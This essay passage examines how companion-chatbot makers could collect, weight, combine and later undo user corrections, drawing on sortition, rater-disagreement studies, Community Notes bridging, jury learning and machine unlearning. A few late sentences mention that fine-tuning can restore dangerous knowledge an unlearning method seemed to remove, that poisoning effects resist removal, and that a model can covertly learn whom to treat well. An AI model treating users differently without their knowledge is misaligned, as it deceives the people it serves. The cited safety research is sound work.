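The largest of these projects is Meta's Community Alignment, a dataset described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025). It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Meta paid participants between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on education and country. Only a subset of 2,215 people is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity.

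Before collecting the dataset, Zhang and colleagues ran a separate survey of 15,000 people in the same five countries and found that models' answers varied less than people's preferences, a problem that better recruitment can't solve. Participants chose among replies that expressed different values, such as a religious or a secular answer to someone who is grieving. Their choices varied widely within every country, but nearly all of the 21 leading models tested gave secular answers that emphasised self-expression. The models' English answers suited only 41% of the people surveyed.

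Raters usually choose between replies written by a model. If all the replies are secular, a religious participant can't express a preference for anything else, however carefully the company recruited the panel. When a model wrote four replies separately, in 60% to 80% of cases none expressed traditional values, or none put security first. Asking one model to write four replies together that "represent diverse values" raised the share of sets with at least one traditional reply from 15% to 60%.

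The same thing could happen when users correct companion chatbots. If a woman regenerates a sexist reply and gets three more sexist jokes, she can only pick the mildest, and the company would then record that joke as the reply she preferred.

### Paid people are selected too

Companies already pay people to compare replies, and the resulting models don't serve everybody equally. In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) tested models before and after the training that turns them into chatbots. In one test, a model had to guess a secret word from the transcript of a game in which one player describes the word to another. A Nigerian player described chicken as "what we use to eat our jollof rice", while an American mentioned strips, according to Stanford HAI's *The Challenge of Aligning AI ChatBots* (2024).

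Before training, the models were about equally bad at understanding American, Indian and Nigerian English. Training generally improved all three but helped most with American English, and the gap between dialects grew from about one percentage point to as much as 17.1. Training also moved the models' answers to opinion surveys closer to Americans' answers, relative to those of people in Jordan, China and Nigeria.

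This is only weak evidence about paid raters. Three of the four finished chatbots that Ryan and colleagues tested had learned from GPT-4's preferences rather than people's. Most of the dialect gap appeared at an earlier stage, when the models learned to imitate example replies. The fourth chatbot, Llama 2 Chat, learned from human preferences, but Meta hadn't released the version that preceded this training, so the researchers couldn't isolate the training's effect. Ryan told Stanford HAI that annotators often come from Southeast Asia and suspected that part of the annotation process is biased, but left the question for later research. If annotators follow a Western company's instructions, hiring them elsewhere may not change the result much.

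The evidence of skew in the membership of paid panels is more direct. Kirk and colleagues tried hard to recruit widely, but their participants were still disproportionately white, Western and educated, and all spoke English. People who sign up to a research website are also volunteers, though they join for money rather than because a chatbot offended them.

### Drawing a panel by lot

Organisers of citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people deliberate on a public question, have worked on this problem for years. They typically send invitations to thousands of randomly chosen people. Only 2% to 5% accept, and some groups, such as graduates, accept more often than others. The organisers then draw the panel by lot from those who accepted.

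In *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (selection by lot), Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues (2020) correct the odds in this last step. They estimate how likely each person was to accept and give the less likely people a proportionally better chance of selection. This applies the logic of inverse probability weighting to who takes part instead of how much their answers count.

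Suppose a company invites 4,000 graduates and 6,000 other users. If 4% of the graduates and 2% of the others accept, it has 160 graduates and 120 others to choose from. To select a panel of 40, it gives each of these graduates a 10% chance of being picked and each of the others a 20% chance. On average, the panel will have 16 graduates and 24 others, the same proportions as the people invited.

The organisers don't know who would have refused, so they estimate people's chances of accepting by comparing those who accepted with a survey of the general population. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*, offer a method that doesn't need these estimates. The organisers set quotas, such as 19 to 21 women on a panel of 40, and the software finds a lottery that meets every quota while keeping volunteers' chances of selection as equal as possible.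 It raises the lowest chance as far as it can, then the next lowest, and so on. In one real case, where the average chance was 6.4%, an older method gave at least one volunteer a chance of 0.03% or less, while the new method gave everyone at least 2.6%. The Sortition Foundation, a British organisation, had used the new method for more than 40 panels by June 2021.

The 2021 method is open to manipulation because it does not account for very high chances of selection, according to *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024). A volunteer might gain a place by falsely claiming to belong to a group with few volunteers. A chatbot company could reduce this risk by relying partly on traits it can check, such as how long someone has used the app. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) keeps the selection chances that organisers choose but otherwise makes the panel as random as possible.

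Correcting the odds of selection can't make the people who accept typical of those who refuse. A retired man who agrees to spend his weekends judging chatbots may differ from other retired men in ways that affect his judgments. But he joined before seeing any of the replies, so he can't have joined because one of them offended him. A lottery among people who had already complained would lack this advantage.

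### What a panel cannot see

Panels are bad at noticing harms that take a long time to develop. Conversations in PRISM averaged 3.4 turns, and those in Community Alignment had two to four. Participants in both could write their own messages, but a 70-minute task can't show how a relationship with a companion chatbot affects someone over six months.

The harm may not be visible in any single reply either. "I miss you" is harmless on its own but unpleasant when it is the fifth advance after a user has typed "stop". Many Replika reviewers complained of this kind of persistence. An insult can also hurt because of something the user told the companion weeks before.

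Panellists could read longer transcripts, but if this takes ten minutes instead of one, the same budget covers a tenth as many cases. The company should also ask users before it lets strangers read their romantic conversations. Those who agree will be another self-selected group, and their chats will probably be less embarrassing than those of users who refuse.

A company could also pay a random sample of its existing users to keep notes on their companions for several months. These users would have the long relationship that other panellists lack. But taking notes may lead them to look for problems they would otherwise have ignored, and those who get fed up with the companion may drop out before explaining why.

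### Volunteers find, a panel judges

Volunteers are useful mainly because they notice things, but their main weakness is that their ratings don't show how many others would agree. A company can use their corrections only to choose which replies a panel should judge.

The company would first sample the replies that users had flagged, limit how many came from any one person, and remove private details. It would then add randomly chosen replies that nobody had flagged. The panellists would judge all of them without knowing which had been flagged, and the company would train the model on their verdicts. The figures in the next table are invented.

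| | Flagged replies | Other replies |
|---|---|---|
| Total in the app | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Sample that the panel judges | 500 | 500 |
| Replies that the panel finds harmful | 300 (60%) | 10 (2%) |
| Estimated harmful replies in the app | 6,000 | 19,800 |

The volunteers were useful, since a flagged reply was 30 times as likely as any other to be harmful, but they found only about 23% of the harmful replies. That percentage is a rough estimate because it depends on ten replies, and the true figure could be half or nearly twice as large. Without the unflagged replies, though, the company could not have estimated how much the volunteers missed.

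If five panellists judged each of the thousand replies, at two minutes per judgement, the work would take about 167 hours. At Meta's rates for Community Alignment, that would cost about $5,000 to $15,000.

Under this design, correctors don't influence the verdict on each reply, but they still affect which harms the company addresses first. If nobody over 70 flags anything, insults that mainly affect older people will reach the panel only through the randomly chosen replies, and rare ones may not reach it at all. The panel may also miss the problem the corrector saw. Showing panellists the user's objection would help them understand it but could also sway them. The company could show it to half of them and compare the verdicts.

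None of the three panel projects tested this design. Huang and colleagues had the same people propose rules and vote on them, and the participants in PRISM and Community Alignment didn't judge complaints from ordinary users. The image-search experiment by Kingsley and colleagues came closer to testing the second half of the design, since a large group judged biases that earlier research had identified. But nobody trained a model on the answers. It is unclear whether anyone has tried the whole procedure on a chatbot.

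A fair test would need two models, one trained directly on users' corrections and the other on a panel's verdicts about the same replies. The company would then ask a new random sample of users, including people who had never corrected anything, which model's replies they preferred.

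## Combining corrections that disagree, and whose judgement should count

A well-chosen panel will still disagree about many replies, and so will the volunteers who flagged them. A company needs a rule for combining their judgements before it can train on them. If a companion chatbot tells a user "You're just a woman", the company could let all its users decide whether the remark is demeaning, let only women decide, or act only when people who usually disagree with one another all object.

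Letting everyone decide is the most familiar of these rules. All the app's users are affected by the result, and each gets an equal say. Nobody has to state their gender, and a few easily offended people can't take a villain away from everyone who enjoys him.

The best reason for asking women is that the remark is about them. Many have probably heard it from a boss or a husband and know what tends to follow. A man may see no harm in it because he has never suffered from it. If women are a minority on the app, a vote of all users lets people who aren't the target decide how much women must put up with.

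If a correction needs support from both sides, the largest or most vocal group can't change the chatbot on its own, even by campaigning. The company can also defend the outcome to both sides.

The mathematician Kenneth May showed in 1952 that, between two options, majority rule is the only method that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and always lets one changed vote break a tie. Any other method gives up at least one of these properties. A company that asks only women no longer treats all voters alike, and one that waits for agreement no longer treats the options alike, because one option wins by default whenever the groups disagree.

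The choice of rule matters only when groups judge differently. Suppose 400 women and 600 men use an app. The next table gives two invented sets of reactions to "You're just a woman".

| | Women who object | Men who object | All users who object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad objection | 90% | 60% | 72% |
| Split objection | 75% | 25% | 45% |

If users broadly object to a remark, every rule for combining their corrections will mark it as unacceptable. The result can depend on the rule when most women find the remark demeaning but most users don't.

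### Who finds a remark offensive

Researchers have found such splits in ratings of offensive text, but race and gender explain less of them than one might expect. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 social media posts, five of them anti-Black. On average, Black participants rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness, and white participants rated them 3.59.

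Beliefs made a much larger difference. Participants who scored higher on a questionnaire about racist beliefs found these posts less offensive. The correlation was −0.51, which corresponds to about a quarter of the variation between people, compared with less than 3% for the difference between women and men. Participants with more racist beliefs were also more likely to object to harmless posts in African American English.

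A company that balances its panel by race and gender could therefore still get different verdicts depending on the beliefs of the people it happened to recruit. It also has to decide whether to include racist users' judgements in the average, where they belong if the target population is all users.

Google researchers collected similar evidence on chatbots for *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), in which 104 American raters of varied race, age and gender each judged the same 350 conversations. In these conversations, people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. In one, a person proposed looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully promised to be there when they got back. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) report in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* that 70% of the 23 Black raters called this unsafe, compared with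 36% of the 25 white raters. They picked the conversation as an illustration, so the gap is probably larger than usual, but it shows that an all-white panel could have passed a reply that most Black raters rejected.

In a larger set of 1,340 conversations judged by 252 raters, Homan and colleagues found that race and gender mattered strongly in combination, particularly among South Asian and East Asian women. If a company weights its raters by race and gender separately, it can get both totals right and still underrepresent South Asian or East Asian women.

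Recruiting a varied panel doesn't help much if the company takes a majority vote. Aroyo and colleagues compared the crowd's majority verdict with the verdict of Google's safety experts. In 30% of the conversations, the experts said "unsafe" and the crowd's majority said "safe", while the opposite happened in only 4%. The experts write the company's rating guidelines and may have applied them more strictly, so the gap doesn't prove that the crowd was wrong. But a third of individual ratings were "unsafe", and a majority vote hides many of these.

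People outside a targeted group sometimes see more harm in a post than its members do. For *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025), 828 Americans rated 6,822 posts about eight groups, including women, Muslims and Asian people. Both members of the group concerned and outsiders rated each post. The two sides disagreed on 27.5% of posts, and outsiders more often saw harm. Outsiders rated posts about women, Black people and LGBTQ+ people as more harmful than group members did, and posts about Asian people as less harmful.

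This seems to conflict with the image-search experiment by Kingsley and colleagues, in which people of marginalised genders saw more harm than others. The wording of the question may explain the difference. Suvarna and colleagues asked whether a post would be toxic to the group it targeted, so outsiders had to guess how other people would feel and may have overestimated the offence. The posts were also machine-written, and many had an invented conversation around them. Still, a company that let women decide about remarks on women might correct fewer of those remarks, because some complaints come from people offended on women's behalf.

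Small average differences can also hide large disagreements about particular remarks. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) had African American raters, LGBTQ raters and a control group who were neither judge the same set of more than 25,000 comments. All the raters were American. The control group's odds of calling a comment an attack on someone's identity were only about 6% lower than the African American group's and 10% lower than the LGBTQ group's. But on about one comment in eight, the control group's average toxicity rating differed from the African American group's by at least one point on a four-point scale. The same was true for the LGBTQ group. The control group's ratings were sometimes higher and sometimes lower than the other groups'.

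### What correctors may know that others don't

One comment in that research said a news story had surely left out by oversight that the killer was black and the victims white. None of the control raters called it toxic, but all of the African American raters did. Another comment said sarcastically that a man wasn't "brown enough" for people to call him a terrorist. All of the control raters called that toxic, and none of the African American raters did. Goyal and colleagues chose these examples because the disagreement was so large. The African American raters seem to have understood both comments better, reading the first as an insinuation about Black criminals and the second as a complaint about racism.

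If a chatbot produced the remark about the killer, African American users might well report it more often than others. That difference is skew by the definition used so far, and a company could remove it by reweighting the reports to match all users. The remark would then be judged acceptable, because most users see nothing wrong with it. The company would have an accurate estimate of what its users think, but it would have discarded the judgement of the people who understood the remark.

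The same calculation is harmless when correctors differ from other users only in taste. If they dislike slang, for example, a company has no reason to impose that preference on everyone. But a rating looks the same whether it comes from taste or from knowledge, and weights for age, race and gender can't separate the two.

A company could try to separate them by passing on the corrector's reason. A panellist who missed an insinuation may change their verdict once it is pointed out, but one who understood the remark and enjoyed it probably won't. Showing the objection to only half of the panel, as suggested earlier, would reveal how much the reason matters. Some people will agree with any objection out of politeness, so the company should also include a few weak ones. If panellists give way to those just as often, their change of mind is little evidence that they had missed something.

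Training on the judgements of the people concerned is at least practical. Existing programs for detecting toxic text agreed with group members on only 63.6% of the posts in ModelCitizens. Suvarna and colleagues trained models on the group members' ratings, and these models beat OpenAI's o4-mini by 5.5%. The test used group members' ratings as the right answers, so it shows that a model can learn their judgement but doesn't establish that their judgement should prevail.

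### Rewarding agreement between opponents

Bridging means ranking contributions by approval from people who usually disagree, rather than by total approval. The largest system that works this way is Community Notes on X, formerly Twitter. Volunteers write short notes to correct or explain misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. When the system was called Birdwatch, a note appeared in public if at least 84% of its raters found it helpful, so any group that supplied enough of the raters could get its notes shown. Bridging replaced this rule on 28 February 2022.

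Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, explain the method. It predicts every rating, where 1 is helpful and 0 is not, with this formula:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater leniency + note quality + rater position × note position

Leniency accounts for people who call almost everything helpful. The positions lie on a line, usually with left-wing and right-wing raters towards opposite ends. The system is given no information about anyone's politics. It finds the values that best fit the ratings, so people who like the same notes end up near each other. The last term raises the predicted rating if the rater and the note are on the same side of zero and lowers it if they are on opposite sides.

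Quality is the approval that remains after the model has accounted for positions and leniency. The fitting process penalises large values of quality five times as heavily as large values of position, so it attributes approval to shared viewpoints where it can. A note therefore gets a high quality score only if people at different positions rate it well. X shows a note if its quality reaches about 0.40.

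Suppose the mean and every rater's leniency are zero, with 80% of raters at +1 and 20% at −1. The next table compares a partisan note with one that both sides like.

| | Partisan note | Consensus note |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Position | 0.5 | 0 |
| Predicted rating from people at +1 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Predicted rating from people at −1 | −0.35 | 0.45 |
| Average over all raters | 0.45 | 0.45 |
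| Does X show it? | No | Yes |

The formula can give values below 0, which mean a very low rating. The two notes have the same average, 0.45 (0.8 × 0.65 − 0.2 × 0.35), so an ordinary average would not distinguish them. Bridging shows only the consensus note, even though one side outnumbers the other four to one.

This works only because some raters are at −1. If every rater were at +1, the partisan note would get 0.65 from all of them. A quality of 0.65 and a position of 0 would fit those ratings exactly as well as a quality of 0.15 and a position of 0.5, so there would be no way to tell from the ratings which was right. Bridging can rebalance a lopsided pool of raters, but it can't make up for the missing judgement of a group that isn't in the pool.

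The formula can be applied to the objection that "You're just a woman" is demeaning, with women at −1, men at +1, leniency kept at zero and an overall mean of 0.3. The objection's quality is the average of the women's and the men's approval, minus 0.3, however many people are in each group. If the objection is broad, its quality is 0.75 − 0.3 = 0.45 and it passes. If it is split, its quality is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 and it fails.

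The company could instead ask whether the remark is acceptable. In the split case, 25% of women and 75% of men would say yes, which again gives a quality of 0.2. So both the claim that the remark is demeaning and the claim that it's acceptable fail. X can leave a post without a note when its raters are divided, but a chatbot has to reply with something. Bridging doesn't settle which default to use, so the company must decide in advance whether the chatbot may use a remark only if the remark has broad approval, or may use it unless a correction has broad approval.

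The 2022 version of the system also dropped raters if fewer than 66% of their early ratings matched the notes' provisional results, or if they had written too many unhelpful notes. These filters removed roughly half of all raters and ratings. They are useful against careless or hostile people, but a woman who regularly noticed harm that most others missed would look just as unreliable.

### Community Notes in practice

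X's own early results were encouraging. In a survey experiment in December 2021, people who saw notes chosen by bridging were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by the 84% rule, the reduction was 22%. The company also used that survey to choose its algorithm, which tends to overstate the chosen algorithm's effect. In a new survey four months later, the reduction was 26%, but that survey included notes with lower scores, so the 41% and 26% aren't fully comparable. In a separate experiment on the live site, users who saw notes were 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost those posts.

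Some evidence suggests that bridging also changed how volunteers behave. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, compared 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors before and after the switch. Contributors' ratings became less sharply divided into two camps, including among people who took part in both periods. Negative interactions rose from 32% to 39% of the total, but they followed partisan lines less closely. Ten outside evaluators scored the later notes higher on average, but the sample was only 160 notes, so the difference could be due to chance. Other things on the site changed at the same time, so the new rule may not have caused all of this. The result is consistent with the finding that politically mixed groups of editors produced better Wikipedia articles.

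Most notes never appear because X requires agreement before publishing them. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) analysed 2.33 million notes from the June 2026 public data, of which X had published 10.85%. The share was 27.2% for notes about scams, but only 6.7% for immigration and 6.3% for Israel and Gaza. People of all politics dislike fraud, so bridging works best on topics where people already mostly agree. Sexist remarks in role-play are probably more like immigration than scams in this respect.

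Some unpublished notes deserved to be rejected, so researchers have also taken false posts and checked whether they carried notes. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found that Community Notes had failed to flag 93.1% of false claims about the US midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). Meta's similar system covered just 3% of the false Instagram posts that one fact-checking site had debunked, as Mantzarlis (2026) reports in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*.

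Notes also arrive late. Bertani and colleagues cite research in which displayed notes appeared an average of 26 hours after the post, while the half-life of reposts was about six hours. Delay would matter much less for a chatbot, because a company that retrains its model every few weeks can wait a day for a verdict. X also recalculates a note's status as new ratings come in, so a displayed note can disappear and later return, as Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) describe in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*.

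Few people write notes, and some write far more than others, much as on Wikipedia. About 40,000 people a month were writing them by late 2024, and the top 1% of authors had written 36% of all helpful notes since the start of that year, according to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025). A small minority also casts most of the ratings. Authors tend to write for their own side. Andreou and Sirivianos found that 71.2% of notes fell in the author's own camp, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Low publication rates may make recruitment harder. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) cites evidence that having a note published raises the retention of first-time contributors by 5%.

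AI programs have started to write many of the Community Notes on X. According to *AI Writers on Community Notes*, by the American think tank R Street Institute, they wrote 7.4% of notes from September 2025 to March 2026, and X displayed 18.0% of their notes but 8.9% of those written by people. Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker* links to a report that eight bots now write half of all notes. People still do the rating, which limits how many notes are displayed. R Street calculated that volunteers gave 908 ratings for every human-written note that reached the public, and 304 for every AI-written one.

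A serious obstacle to bridging in chatbots is that usually only one person sees a companion's reply, whereas thousands can see the same post on X and rate the same note. The Birdwatch model needed at least five ratings on each note and ten from each rater. A company would have to show each disputed reply to a panel or treat many similar replies as one, but a joke that is affectionate in one chat may be cruel in another.

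### Disagreements that the system can't see

Bridging also depends on the system finding the disagreement that matters. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) explains that X judges whether a note's raters are diverse only by how they have rated other notes, not by stated traits such as gender or party. It places the raters on a single line.

Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether one line is enough. They fitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and found that a second line clearly improved its predictions of unseen ratings, while a third added almost nothing. They interpret the first line as left versus right and the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news. People's positions on a second line learned from other topics also helped predict their ratings of notes on COVID and Ukraine, so the line reflects more than a note's subject.

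They then looked at notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided raters politically. X had published 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement on the second line, and 11.7% of those that caused the most. The single-line model rates the most divisive of these notes as politically neutral and not very helpful, although people at one end of the second line find them helpful. Adding a second line wouldn't by itself get these notes published, because their quality score is low either way, and some may deserve that score. But it would help the company tell a note that divided its audience from a poor one.

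A companion app could have the same problem. If its users disagree mostly about how explicit the romance should be, the model will place them along a scale based on that disagreement. Women who object to "You're just a woman" may be at both ends of the scale, and so may men who don't. It would then look as if people of all kinds find the objection unconvincing, although most women agree with it. Nobody seems to have tested which disagreements would emerge from companion users' ratings. The company could group women and men separately, but only if it knows users' gender.

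Small groups face a simpler difficulty, a shortage of raters. Only 1,921 of the notes that Andreou and Sirivianos analysed were in Greek script, and X had published 7.76% of them. These notes had a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes. After adjusting for the number of ratings, the Greek rate rose to 11.68%, about the same as the overall rate. The formula therefore wasn't treating Greek notes worse, and a company would have to fix the shortage by recruiting more raters.

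### Juries and worse-served groups

Researchers have proposed several other ways to stop a majority from always winning. The next table applies each one to "You're just a woman" and shows whether, or how often, the chatbot would give a milder reply instead.

| Rule | Broad objection | Split objection |
|---|---|---|
| Train on all users' judgements | Almost always | 12% of the time |
| Train on women's judgements | Almost always | Almost always |
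| Bridging, if corrections need broad approval | Yes | No |
| Jury of six women and six men | Yes, by 9 votes to 3 | Tie, 6 votes to 6 |
| Train for the worse-served gender | Always | Half of the time |
| Let each user choose | For 72% of users | For 45% of users |

The figures are for a case where everyone who objects prefers the milder reply and everyone else prefers the insult. The first two rows use the earlier formula for reinforcement learning with a pooled reward model and a penalty strength of 0.1.

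*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) introduced a system that combines people's judgements by simulating juries. It learns from ratings by people whose characteristics are known, and predicts how each of them would judge a new item. Whoever runs the system decides how many seats on the jury go to each kind of person. For each new item, the system draws many juries with that mix, predicts every juror's verdict and averages the verdicts within each jury. The final result is the median of those averages.

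Jury learning makes the choice of judges explicit and lets a company vary it by remark. The company might give most seats to disabled people for a joke about wheelchairs and most seats to women for "You're just a woman". But the allocation of seats largely determines the verdict. If the split objection goes to a jury of eight women and four men, the expected result is 7 votes to 5 against the remark. With five women and seven men, close to their shares of users, the expected result is 6.5 to 5.5 in the remark's favour. The company still has to defend its allocation, but critics can at least see it.

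The jurors are also only predictions based on real people's ratings. If only three disabled people contributed ratings, the system can still fill six seats with disabled jurors by reusing those three, whose views may be unusual. The predictions also can't detect a new kind of insult that is unlike anything those people rated before.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) changes the training instead. The usual method maximises the average reward over everybody. The alternative is to estimate a separate reward for each group and train the chatbot to make the lowest group's reward as high as possible:

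maximise, over possible models, the smallest of (average reward of group 1, average reward of group 2, …)

In a small experiment, one group wanted text with a positive tone and another wanted short text. The model learned to write short, positive sentences. This is the method's best case, because one reply could satisfy both groups. A companion chatbot might do something similar if it could keep the playboy's swagger without the contempt for women.

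Suppose the chatbot can give only the insult or the milder reply. Let m be the share of the time it gives the milder reply, and let each group's reward be the share of replies that suit its members. In the split case, the women's reward is 0.25 + 0.5m and the men's is 0.75 − 0.5m. The lower of the two is highest when they are equal, at m = 0.5. A chatbot trained to maximise the lower reward would therefore insult women half of the time, and each group's reward would be only 0.5.

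That result depends on counting a man's disappointment at a tame reply as equal to a woman's humiliation at an insult. Most people would reject this, but preference data can't correct it. Because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gap between two scores, a company could add 5 points to every score in the women's reward model without changing how well it fits their choices, and the men would then look like the worse-served group. To compare groups, the company has to set a common zero and a common scale, which means deciding how much an insult hurts compared with a dull reply. It could ask people how strongly they feel, though some will exaggerate once they know their answers count.

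### When there are more than two replies

Majority rule can also fail to pick a winner when the chatbot has three or more possible replies. Suppose it could insult the user, tease her without contempt, or step out of character and decline, and the users fall into three equal groups. Fans of the playboy rank the insult first, the tease second and declining last. The second group likes role-play but not contempt, so it ranks the tease first, declining second and the insult last. The third group would rather the chatbot declined, but finds open sexism easier to deal with than sexism that passes for charm, so it ranks declining first, the insult second and the tease last.

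Two-thirds of users then prefer the insult to the tease, two-thirds prefer the tease to declining, and two-thirds prefer declining to the insult. Whichever reply the chatbot gives, most users would prefer a particular alternative. The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century. A pooled reward model can't represent such a cycle, because it has to give each reply a single score. In this example all three scores would be equal, and a chatbot that started out equally likely to give each reply would keep giving the insult a third of the time, although two-thirds of users would rather it declined.

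The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no voting method avoids all such problems. If there are at least three options and people may rank them in any order, no method of combining their rankings into one can meet all three of these modest conditions: the combined ranking puts A above B if everybody does; the order of A and B in it depends only on how people rank those two; and no single person's ranking always decides the result.

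Some methods are still better than others under Arrow's theorem, which assumes that people only give rankings. A company can avoid the theorem by also measuring how strongly people feel, but it then faces the problem of comparing an insult with a dull reply again. Cycles are also impossible if all the replies lie on one scale, say from most to least offensive, and each person likes a reply less the further it is from their favourite. But the third group in the example doesn't fit that pattern, and real disagreements often involve more than one scale, as Community Notes shows.

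In practice, the second of Arrow's conditions may cause the most trouble. Under many methods, whether the insult ranks above the tease can depend on which other replies were compared with them. The company chooses those replies, or lets a model generate them, so it can influence the result without changing anyone's vote.

### Letting each user choose

Unlike Wikipedia's editors, a chatbot company doesn't have to settle on one version for everyone. It could train a separate model for each community or let people choose what their own companion may say. The woman who objects to "You're just a woman" would then stop hearing it, even if the woman who enjoys a playboy with old-fashioned prejudices kept him.

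Separate models for each community are the weaker option. A community with few correctors provides little training data, as the shortage of Greek ratings suggests, and someone has to decide who belongs to it. A model for women would also overrule the 25% of women who don't object in the split case. Personal settings avoid this because each person chooses only for themselves.

Users' own settings don't protect anyone outside the chat, however. If a man's chatbot companion agrees with him every evening that women are stupid, the women he works with may suffer for it, and they can't change his settings. It's uncertain how often contempt in role-play carries over into life. But because it might, some people will want a say in what other people's companions tell them, and a company might refuse to offer certain settings however many users ask for them.

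A visible setting is also safer than a model that learns whom to treat well without users knowing, because the user has at least chosen the setting. Experiments by Williams and colleagues produced a model of that kind.

Many people never open the settings, so the company still has to pick a default. In the split case, if such remarks are on by default, 45% of users may be insulted before they learn they can turn them off. If the remarks are off, the other 55% may find the playboy a little tame until they change a setting, which is less harmful. For remarks that demean women, the company could therefore base the default on women's judgement, even when most users see no harm, and leave adults free to change it for themselves.

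## Giving chatbot corrections a record, a review and a way to be undone

A company will make some wrong decisions whichever rule it uses to combine corrections, and users can challenge a decision only if they know about it. A Wikipedia editor can look up what happened to almost any edit, but the woman who gave "You're just a woman" a single star has no record of what happened to her rating.

| | Wikipedia edit | Chatbot correction |
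|---|---|---|
| Visible to others | Yes, in the page's public history | Usually only to the user and the company |
| Tied to a shared text | Yes | No, each reply belongs to one chat |
| Discussed | Yes, if someone objects | Rarely, and not with the user |
| Decided under a written rule | Yes, under public policies | Perhaps, but users don't see the rule |
| Reversible | Usually within seconds | Easily before training, with difficulty afterwards |
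| Attributable | To a public account | Often not, because companies may remove the user's ID |

Without a shared text, it is also hard to trace the effect of a correction. A chatbot writes a new reply every time, so one user may get an insulting reply and another a respectful one on the same evening. If its replies become more respectful after an update, nobody can tell from them whose correction was responsible.

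### Undoing a correction before and after training

Before training starts, a company can undo a correction by deleting both the correction and anything made from it from the dataset. For example, another model may have read the user's complaint and written a better reply, which would also have to be deleted. To find these records without keeping the user's name, the company could give each correction a random receipt number and share that number with the user.

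Training then spreads the correction's effect across billions of weights, and later examples change those weights again, so engineers can't simply delete the correction from the model.

The quickest remedy is to restore an earlier model, as OpenAI did after the GPT-4o update. This also discards every improvement in the withdrawn version.

A more precise remedy is to retrain without the correction. If the correction entered only during fine-tuning, the company can start from a copy of the model saved before fine-tuning and retrain the reward model and the chatbot, without repeating the much larger first stage of training. But a correction that changed one version of the chatbot may also have changed the conversations used to train the next, and deleting the original record won't undo those changes.

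The third remedy is machine unlearning, which adjusts the finished model so that it resembles one that never saw the data. A standard definition compares the adjusted model with a retrained one. Both procedures involve some randomness, so the definition compares the chances that each will produce a model in any given set R:

Pr(retrained model in R) ≤ e^ε × Pr(adjusted model in R) + δ

The same must hold with the two models swapped. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, an outcome can be at most about 11% more likely under one procedure than under the other. A user can't check this by chatting with a single model.

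In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) point out that meeting this definition may not change what a model does. They imagine removing two circles and a star from a model's training data. The model still recognises the circles because it learned from many others, but it gets the star wrong because there were few other stars.

Corrections should behave similarly, so withdrawals matter most in small groups, where few others have made the same point. If the woman withdraws her objection and thousands of others have objected to similar remarks, the chatbot probably won't change. But if a Deaf user withdraws the only objection to a joke about sign language, the chatbot may start telling it again.

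Triantafillou and colleagues call removing one person's corrections "untraining". They reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole behaviour, including the influence of examples that nobody has identified. A company would need unlearning if a wave of complaints had made its companion chatbots too cautious to flirt. Unlearning is harder because developers may be unable to list every example of the behaviour, as the researchers acknowledge.

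Recent tests of removal are discouraging. In *MUSE* (2025), Shi, Lee and colleagues tested eight methods of making models forget news articles and Harry Potter books. Most methods reduced the models' ability to recite the texts, but they often damaged other abilities and worked poorly when removal requests came one after another, as users' withdrawals would.

Removed material can also come back. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025), Łucki and colleagues found that training on only ten unrelated examples could restore most of the dangerous knowledge that one method had apparently removed. Xu, Yue and colleagues found in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2026) that models can seem to forget something and then recover it after a little more training. This matters for chatbots because companies keep fine-tuning them. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*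 (2026) is one attempt to prevent such recovery.

Pawelczyk and colleagues tried to remove the effects of deliberately corrupted training data, a case closer to bad corrections. The existing methods they tested failed even with a lot of computing power (*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, 2025).

These experiments mostly concern facts, passages of text or planted errors. Removing a preference learned from ratings could be easier or harder, and nobody seems to have tried it on a companion chatbot. For now, a company that wants corrections to be reversible should review them before training.

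### Editors who label data together

Some Wikipedia editors have tried reviewing data for an AI system. *Wikibench* (Kuo, Halfaker and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool for building a dataset to test programs that detect damaging edits. While checking a recent edit, an editor can label it as damaging or not, say whether it seems to be in good faith, and mark the label as uncertain. Each labelled edit gets a public page that shows everyone's labels and has a place to discuss them.

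The page also has a primary label, which is supposed to represent the group's consensus. It starts as the first person's label, and anyone can change it. The software doesn't count votes, because Wikipedia's editors prefer to settle disagreements through argument. Individual labels stay on the page, so the dataset also preserves dissent.

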